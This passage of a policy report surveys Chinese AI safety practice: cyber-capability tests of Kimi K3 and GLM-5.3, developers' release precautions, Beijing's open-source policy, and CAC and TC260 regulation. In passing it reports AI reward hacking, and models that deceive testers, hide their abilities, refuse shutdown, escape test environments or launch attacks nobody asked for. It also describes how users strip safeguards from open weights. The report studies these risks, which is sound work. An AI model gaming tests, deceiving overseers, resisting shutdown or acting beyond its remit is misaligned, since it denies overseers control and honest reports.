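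CAICT is close to the industry, but it has published some unflattering results. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

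CAICT anonymised most of these figures, so they put less pressure on the companies than they could, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out. Customers cannot tell which two models were high risk, so neither developer's reputation suffers. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for testing in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Public results would be an improvement, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

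CAICT says that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, CAICT reported that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content security risk. It treats loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it expects severe harm, but not soon. The coding tests are something of an exception, and they suggest that hacking is the frontier risk CAICT takes most seriously.

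### The British and American test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before it published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. One of the two tests they used, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

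The second test simulates an attack on a small corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best US models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

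K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. To measure maximum ability, the testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The comparison of abilities is therefore reasonably fair, but an ordinary customer would have met more resistance from the US models than from K3.

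The assessment was preliminary. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. The evidence of a large gap in ability is still convincing because K3 fell well behind on both tests.

The safeguards finding is more informative about Moonshot's conduct, because Moonshot was also selling K3 as a service, where it could have blocked such requests. A developer could argue that safeguards on an open model are pointless because users can remove them, but that argument doesn't apply to a service the developer runs itself.

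### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, three weeks after the K3 assessment, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai said the model's hacking skills had improved faster than it expected late in training. It published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and spent the two weeks evaluating it with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It then released the weights on schedule.

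Later tests showed that the concern was justified. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 the best at hacking of the open-weight models it evaluated, about four months behind the US frontier. Anthropic also ran ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 succeeded from start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, succeeded in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but its results fit CAISI's four-month estimate well.

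*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences, and later developed a less capable version for the public. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that came close to it on these tests.

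The staged release let security partners look for flaws before attackers had their own copies, and it gave Z.ai a chance to discover a reason not to publish. Stronger controls are less useful than the delay because users can strip them from published weights, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance. If it had been seriously prepared to withhold the model, it would more likely have said that it would publish the weights if the tests went well.

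Z.ai also had commercial reasons for the delay. For two weeks it was presumably the only company that could sell access to GLM-5.3, and warning that a model is too good at hacking also advertises its abilities. Moonshot had already waited 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, but did not present this as a hacking precaution. Z.ai added a safety reason for the delay and outside testing during it, and people can now ask its competitors why they have not done the same.

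### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. It removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and from its simulated reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

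Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse. A user who fine-tunes away a refusal regains an ability the model already had, but a user who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the data and train the model on it. The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so the precaution only slowed the increase in danger.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The word "absolute" suggests that the frontier includes closed American models. If so, the aim won't restrict what Moonshot publishes until its models catch up with the best American ones in hacking. K3 and GLM-5.3 would both have met it easily.

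There are at least three possible motives. Moonshot may have been responding to the criticism of K3. It may have expected foreign customers to prefer a model with less hacking ability that could still write ordinary software. Or it may have been anticipating government restrictions, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools eight days earlier. The published draft cannot have prompted the filtering, because eight days is far too short to train a model of this size, but Moonshot could have heard about the plans earlier. Whatever the motive, Moonshot gave up fairly little, because it kept the coding skills that most customers pay for.

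### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba

DeepSeek's most important safety document is its December 2026 risk policy, in which it promises to withhold unsafe weights. It had already published some technical work. Concordia AI reported in October on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in agents, which is when a system scores well without doing its assigned task. This matters for safety because an agent that cheats its tests may also hide problems from its developer. It matters just as much for sales, because nobody wants to pay for a coding agent that makes a test pass without fixing the program. DeepSeek would therefore have good reason to do this work even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk. The risk policy is better evidence of a norm, because DeepSeek could lose users and attention by withholding a finished model.

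Concordia reported in the same October briefing that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) carried reports in August that ByteDance was developing a model to rival Mythos. A company with that ambition needs safety staff, if only to deal with regulators and large customers, so the department alone does not show that ByteDance would hold anything back. A better test is whether its staff can delay a launch. ByteDance does have more options than its open-weight competitors, because its main models run on its own servers.

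Alibaba's releases show that withholding weights is not in itself a sign of caution. Early in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks it most likely did so because of its cloud business. With Qwen 3.8 it resumed publishing the weights of its largest models and sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host them. Safety seems to have played little part in either decision.

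Close observers of the industry doubt that Chinese developers prioritise safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told its researchers that American limits on computing power made this worse by leaving less for testing. A chip shortage could explain why a company runs fewer tests, but publishing the results of the tests it does run takes hardly any computing power.

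A norm about hacking seems to be forming among the open-weight developers. Within four months, Z.ai delayed a release, Moonshot filtered its training data, and DeepSeek promised to withhold weights it could not show to be safe. But the norm is still weak. Each company chose its own precaution, and none has yet given up publishing a flagship model because of the norm. There is also little sign of a similar norm for biological weapons or loss of control.

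### How Western developers compare

Western developers are still well ahead of Chinese ones on testing and disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document how they evaluate dangerous capabilities and use outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. These limits have no end date, unlike Z.ai's two-week limit.

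Their practices have large gaps too. None of the nine companies had run controlled experiments on whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing one model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule its safety advisory group, so insiders have the final say on releases, much as they do at DeepSeek, where managers and staff decide.

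The clearest difference is that the Chinese companies are adding precautions, from a very low base, while the leading American ones have loosened their pledges to pause. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements on similar grounds. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

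Moonshot's limit on hacking depends on competitors in much the same way. If Moonshot holds back only what would extend the frontier, each more capable American model raises the level of capability at which it may publish weights. American companies can then cite Moonshot's release as a reason to relax their own conditions. Both sides could keep their commitments while the models available to everyone became steadily more dangerous.

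## Why the Chinese government supports open models

The Chinese government allowed Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish near-frontier weights. It could have stopped them legally or informally, so Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. China's leaders have endorsed open source since 2017, and most of their reasons still hold. But they have also asked for security in the same documents, so their endorsement does not guarantee that they will keep allowing such releases.

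### "Open source and openness"

The phrase "Open-Source and Open" (开源开放) goes back to the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its AI goals up to 2030. It is one of the plan's four basic principles, and it calls for companies, universities and research institutes to share their innovations and for civilian and military researchers to exchange technology. The plan also calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It was almost certainly not written with large language models in mind, because Google researchers had only just published the design that made them possible.

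The phrase "open source" has stayed vague. State media used it for cloud computing and data sets before ChatGPT appeared, and for chip architecture as recently as March 2026, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an Australian analysis in The Strategist. Chinese also has one word for both open source and open weights. An official who promises open source may therefore mean shared tools, data or research, and Beijing could restrict frontier weights without formally abandoning the slogan.

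In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Webster traces this pairing, which is standard in Chinese policy, to a 2014 statement by Xi Jinping that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". Growth funds a strong state and depends on a stable one. The formula leaves room for the two aims to conflict but does not rank them, so officials can cite it both for releasing a model and for withholding one. Security here also includes not depending on foreign technology, and open models make China more secure by reducing that dependence.

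The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan to spread AI through the economy, introduced practical measures. It supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and recognise it in academics' careers. It also describes AI as an international public good and promises to help developing countries build up their abilities. These measures reward openness but don't require any company to publish a model. The plan covers strengthening security in a separate item. A later plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, promises a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and better security governance in the same sentence (CSET translation).

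By March 2026 the official tone was more cautious. Premier Li Qiang still stressed open-source AI in the annual work report, but the new five-year plan emphasised "orderly" development, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's language on AI oddly subdued for an industry doing so well.

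### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals. The first was to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was to make AI "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep it under human control. He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a complaint China often makes about American export controls. He called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

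In Chinese, Xi said that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). The official English version reads that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weighting and sounds more cautious.

Specialists who discussed the speech in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, found the safety passages more novel than the line on open source. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it only in passing. But Arcesati doubted that Xi meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by loss of control. "Control" in Chinese policy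 can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech defined control broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. The speech is good evidence that safety has become a higher priority for China's leaders, but weaker evidence of which dangers worry them.

Xi did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models. Alex He (2026) notes in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that neither the speech nor the conference chair's statement explicitly committed China to open-source models. The chair's statement praised open-source ecosystems but also called on governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist interprets this as allowing companies to close their models if they need the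 money.

### What China gains from openness

The reason analysts cite most often is China's shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang write that China, unable to match American spending on hardware, compensates in software by releasing models and letting developers around the world improve them. Foreign hosts can also serve users whom the Chinese companies lack the chips to serve. Washington can restrict chip exports, but Cheung and Wang found no American legal tool for controlling published weights. The shortage cannot have prompted the policy, because the State Council adopted its open-source principle five years before the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. It is better seen as a reason to keep the policy, which would weaken if Chinese chips caught up.

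Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its processors. When a developer publishes its weights, any Chinese chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to the model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that domestic products were quickly eroding Nvidia's CUDA advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The government's 2025 plan calls for better AI chips and the software to go with them, and USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a US congressional commission, describes pressure from Chinese leaders on AI companies to use domestic hardware. DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights privately, so publication mainly helps smaller chipmakers that have no such arrangement.

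The evidence is better for a third motive, influence in developing countries, because officials state it openly. Li Qiang said at WAIC in 2025 that China would "actively promote" open-source AI and share its advances, particularly with developing countries, Seed Daily reported. In 2026 Xi added 5,000 training places over five years, and China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Some governments are already building on Chinese models, including that of Singapore, a wealthy country, which based a recent national model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees a rare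 chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while there is no cheap, open American alternative.

Open weights are a weak way to create dependence, though. A government that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if its relations with China worsen, and Beijing could withhold only future versions. Any lasting influence would have to come from updates, cloud services, training and standards.

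China values the same freedom for itself. A ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A closed Chinese model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still cut off the service. With the weights, the government, banks and the military can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026 that open weights were "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". The risk of losing access is real, since Anthropic cut off international access to Claude Fable 5. The Strategist notes that Z.ai released a large open model the next day.

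Openness brings the companies attention, investors and staff. Liang also argues that DeepSeek loses less from openness than outsiders assume. In Alex He's summary, anyone may download the model, but running it well is difficult and running it very cheaply is harder still, so DeepSeek keeps an advantage over others who host its models. This is plausible for a company known for its efficient engineering, but less so when that company is short of chips and has to compete with better-equipped hosts running its own model. Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of outside hosts' revenue, which suggests that they lose sales when others host their models without paying them.

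Some of these reasons do not require publishing the best models. Chinese ministries and chipmakers could get weights under private licences. Influence abroad depends on publication, but a model a generation old may be enough for a developing country that wants a tutoring or farming service. The companies have the most to lose from a restriction on the best models, because their flagship models make them famous.

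### Companies that close models anyway

Some companies already keep their best models closed without any order from Beijing. ByteDance publishes some models but not its flagship image and video generators or its main Doubao models. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 proprietary, then announced on 19 July 2026 that Qwen 3.8 would be open. According to The Strategist, this was probably because Xi had praised openness two days earlier. However, Alibaba's rival Moonshot had launched K3 the day before Xi spoke, and that open model topping a coding leaderboard would have been reason enough for Alibaba to open Qwen 3.8. The timing does not show which mattered more.

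Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist in May that the research team favoured openness because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Schaefer expects the pressure to close models to grow as training gets more expensive. Tang Jie of Z.ai had already argued in the Party newspaper People's Daily in May 2025 that open and closed source were "two legs" that the industry should use together. A company could therefore close its flagship model without looking politically disloyal.

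### How firm is the support?

Many commentators took Xi's speech as a firm commitment. Quartz (2026), for example, wrote that Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment holds a more careful version of this view. According to The Strategist, he argues that open source has too many political advantages for the Party to drop it. Moonshot and Z.ai have since continued to publish the weights of their flagship models, which offers some support for this view.

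Webster, writing in August, thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The text of the speech and officials' actions at the time are both consistent with that view. In early July, nine days before Xi encouraged open source, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

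Cheung and Wang expect a compromise in which ordinary models stay open while the state reviews or restricts the most sensitive ones, as several Chinese legal scholars have proposed. The Strategist also expects a mix of open and restricted models. This view gained support in October, when Beijing proposed export controls that cover some AI technology. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was showing it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

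As of December 2026, Cheung and Wang's reading seems the best guide to where policy is heading. Webster is still right that Beijing has not settled where the top tier begins. DeepSeek has drawn a line of its own. In each area of risk, 刘 reports, its December policy sorts models into three levels:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish them once they pass its safety tests.
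- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled services. They need further risk analysis, safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or beat those frontier models. DeepSeek may publish them only if tests show a sufficient safety margin.

Kimi K3 would have rated L2 for hacking ability, since it beat every earlier open model but trailed the leading American models badly. A government using this scale would have allowed K3 after some extra checks. DeepSeek says it will keep releasing open-weight models, partly because they help society defend itself.

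### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster considers four developments that might lead the government to restrict open releases. The least likely seems to be one that foreigners often suggest, that dissidents might use open models against the Party. Webster points out that people in China face several layers of identity checks and surveillance when they go online and try to reach a large audience. Developers also train some political discipline into the models, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

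Neither a model's political training nor the cost of running it is much of an obstacle to dissidents on its own, because users can fine-tune a model to remove its political limits, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. But dissidents would still need to reach people through platforms that the state monitors. Banning Chinese releases would not help the government much, since dissidents could use American or French open models instead.

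Cyberattacks are a more serious possibility. Officials might fear that criminals or hostile states would use a Chinese model to attack Chinese systems, or that the world would blame China for a disaster, as many people did over Covid. Webster nevertheless sees reasons for officials to wait. China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, who do not need a Chinese model. Attackers also need expertise and computing power, and perhaps few groups have both, want to attack China and lack only a better open model.

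This argument about expertise is getting weaker, because CAICT's coding tests showed that people without expertise can sometimes obtain working attack code from Chinese open models. Webster also asked whether officials would accept the open release of a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Officials came close to answering that within two weeks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests, and nobody in Beijing visibly stopped it.

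In October, however, the government proposed its export controls, which include some AI hacking tools. Cyber risk has therefore probably done more than any other danger to push Beijing towards restrictions, though it may not be the only motive. The July talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and Arcesati found it unclear whether officials feared unsafe models or the loss of Chinese know-how. This matters to foreign governments because, if the concern is know-how, Beijing might restrict a harmless model with a valuable design and permit a dangerous one that foreigners could already match.

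Biological or chemical misuse has had less visible effect on policy so far. Webster thinks a convincing demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, might shock leaders into action. But they could respond by requiring developers to filter dangerous material out of training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests, rather than by banning open release. Filtering is more useful for open weights, and Moonshot has already tried it with hacking data. Beijing might still decide that refusals were enough. Webster argues that the decision depends on what Chinese officials consider sufficient, which may be less than foreign safety researchers would want.

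Finally, officials may be counting on early warning from the United States. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced models prove unexpectedly dangerous, American companies will probably discover it before Chinese ones do. Beijing could then block the next open release or copy whatever precautions worked.

Relying on American companies to discover dangers first is sensible if Chinese models lag far behind and the Americans report what they find, but neither condition is certain. GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind American models in hacking, and American companies do not publish everything they learn from unreleased models. Some dangers may also appear first in open models, because people can remove their safeguards and run them without a developer monitoring their use. In that case, the weights would already be public by the time Beijing reacted.

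刘 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek published its risk policy on 3 December, and 刘 presents this as part of the same shift in the industry. The Chinese government has announced no new limit on open releases in response. This is only a partial test of its support for open models, because two American companies slowing down as a precaution is a much weaker signal than an accident and also gives Chinese developers a chance to catch up.

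## Chinese regulation and technical standards

Chinese AI law applies mainly to services that the public can use. A company that offers a chatbot in mainland China must assess the chatbot for safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. A company that only publishes a model's weights does not seem to need the CAC's permission. Technical standards could close this gap. The newest official guidance plainly describes the dangers of open models, but most of it is voluntary.

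### Filing a chatbot

The binding rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with six other central government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt.

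Only providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" have to file, a phrase the Measures do not define. An earlier draft would have required a security assessment for every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final rule is narrower, but it almost certainly covers a general chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people.

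The company first tests its own service. The Measures set no pass mark, so TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set one in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became a recommended national standard. The company must compile at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

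The CAC's provincial office reviews the application before the national CAC decides. An approved service receives a filing number, which it must display with the model's name. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration. By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps, more than half of each during that year, according to the consultancy China Policy.

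Filing works as a licence because a company needs a filing number before it can launch. The Measures contain no procedure for a refusal, so in practice the company has to fix its service and try again. If it launches anyway, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious. Other laws add further penalties, including prosecution if the company has committed a crime. The Measures do not stop a company that fails from using the model internally or training a stronger one.

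Regulators keep some power after launch. Providers must stop illegal output, correct it through steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The Chinese government can therefore learn far more about a model than the outsiders who grade companies on what they publish. But inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential, so little of this information is likely to reach foreign governments.

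### What the tests leave out

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. These groups closely follow the Measures, which prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism and require companies to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics. No group deals specifically with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

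There is some overlap, since the Measures also prohibit content that advocates terrorism or endangers national security, which would presumably include a recipe for a nerve agent. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, which AI Safety in China summarised in 2025, classify a model sharing hacking techniques as a content security incident. But these rules cover the content a service gives its users, so a developer could comply by training its model to refuse dangerous questions, without finding out what the model could do if it answered them. Checking for refusals is a reasonable test for a closed chatbot, but it is the wrong test for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals.

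### Publishing weights without a service

Publishing weights almost certainly falls outside the filing duty. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a service, and weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. In a *Science* article, the lead drafters of two proposed Chinese AI laws, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote that Chinese regulation exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. However, the Measures never mention open source, so this exemption depends on how the CAC interprets "service". The CAC could try to argue that a company publishing weights for the Chinese public is providing one.

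The large developers have to file anyway because they run chatbots or APIs in China, but the filing covers only the service. DeepSeek has to file for its Chinese app but not for releasing the weights, even when the app runs the same model. A Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on those weights has to file for its own service, while an American company that hosts them only for customers in Texas does not. The system therefore protects people in China much better than it protects foreigners, who can get the same weights without the filters.

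### Sites that host open models

Chinese regulators can act against published weights through the sites that host them. The CAC runs recurring enforcement drives called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which began as efforts to clean up online content and now extend to open-source communities. China Policy reports that a site can face penalties if it fails to verify users' identities, has no emergency procedures or is slow to remove problematic models and data sets.

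This is China's closest equivalent to a recall, but it is weak because it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. ModelScope, the main Chinese hosting site, has about 170,000 models, while Hugging Face, which is based outside China, has more than two million. It is also unclear what makes a model "problematic". Given how the campaigns began, officials are probably more likely to act on political content than on hacking ability.

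A draft voluntary national standard would set technical requirements for these platforms. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud and the OpenAtom Foundation, a non-profit that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded in 2020 with the industry ministry's backing. OpenAtom incubates open-source projects, runs their communities and sits on national standards committees. It can affect what the state buys, though it is not a regulator. Government buyers and large companies worry about relying on software that a single firm controls, and a project run through OpenAtom looks more like shared infrastructure.

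Xie Shaofeng, who has chaired OpenAtom since March 2026, spent two decades at the industry ministry and has called for stronger safeguards on product security, ethics and privacy. The foundation could in principle make safety testing a condition of its support, but this would have little effect on frontier models because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish their flagship models themselves and already have many users.

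Regulating individual sectors may be a better way to get binding rules. In January 2024, the central bank issued three standards on how financial institutions manage and evaluate open-source software, and China Policy expects other sectors to follow. If a bank has to evaluate a model before using it, the developer has a reason to test the model, though mainly for the faults that worry banks.

### How TC260 turns guidance into standards

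TC260 works under the CAC and brings regulators, laboratories and companies together to write technical documents. These differ in how strongly they bind companies. A framework describes risks and suggests remedies, and a practice guide gives companies more detailed advice. A recommended national standard, marked GB/T, is also voluntary, but regulators and customers can ask companies to meet it. Only a mandatory standard, marked GB, binds companies by itself.

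Guidance can become a standard quickly. TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it four months later. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. They compare the framework to the voluntary AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn the framework into standards and regulation much faster.

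The speed depends on the subject. Labelling helps officials control information, which has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. Work on frontier risks has produced less. The emergency guidelines of September 2025, which are only a practice guide, sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies to set up response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents. They cover harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, but do not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Their main remedies are to suspend the service or retrain the model, but a developer cannot do either to copies of the model that other people are running.

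Companies help write these documents, which makes them more practical and perhaps more lenient. A January 2026 TC260 draft guide on using AI safely lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's Volcano Engine among its drafters. It does not list DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, although the list is incomplete. The firms that publish the strongest open models may therefore have less say in the standards than their larger rivals.

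### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has revised its nonbinding framework every September, and each of the three versions has come closer to the concerns of foreign safety researchers.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already covered some extreme dangers, including malicious actors gaining knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and AI developing self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But Geopolitechs likens the framework to a declaration, because it set out goals and principles with little on how to carry them out.

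Version 2.0, of September 2025, contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Its only proposed remedy was to better assess how such flaws spread. It gave more useful advice on other frontier risks, telling developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and to build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Excluding the data suits open-weight models, and Moonshot later did something similar with hacking data, but whoever runs an open model can remove an off switch.

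A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addressed the central problem much more directly, warning that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit. The framework describes models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse to shut down, and models that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems. It warns that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that agents may launch attacks nobody asked for. The preface says that self-improving AI could develop beyond human prediction and control.

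These are the dangers that Western frontier safety frameworks are meant to address, and Chinese regulators helped describe them. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that its data and technology centre helped draft the text. Days earlier, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator was flagging risks from loss of control and from AI in biology.

The framework still lets companies decide whether to publish. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that version 3.0 was not mandatory but that regulators might use it as a benchmark. Wen added that the framework calls for stronger management of open-source safety (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, spoke of wanting to check companies by combining their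 self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, which would be a big improvement on the industry pledges.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

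### Zhou Bowen's working group and mutual recognition

A new TC260 working group on AI safety is responsible for turning frontier risks into standards. TC260 announced the group on 20 March 2026, with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. Previously, a single group covered AI safety and other new technologies, such as quantum computing.

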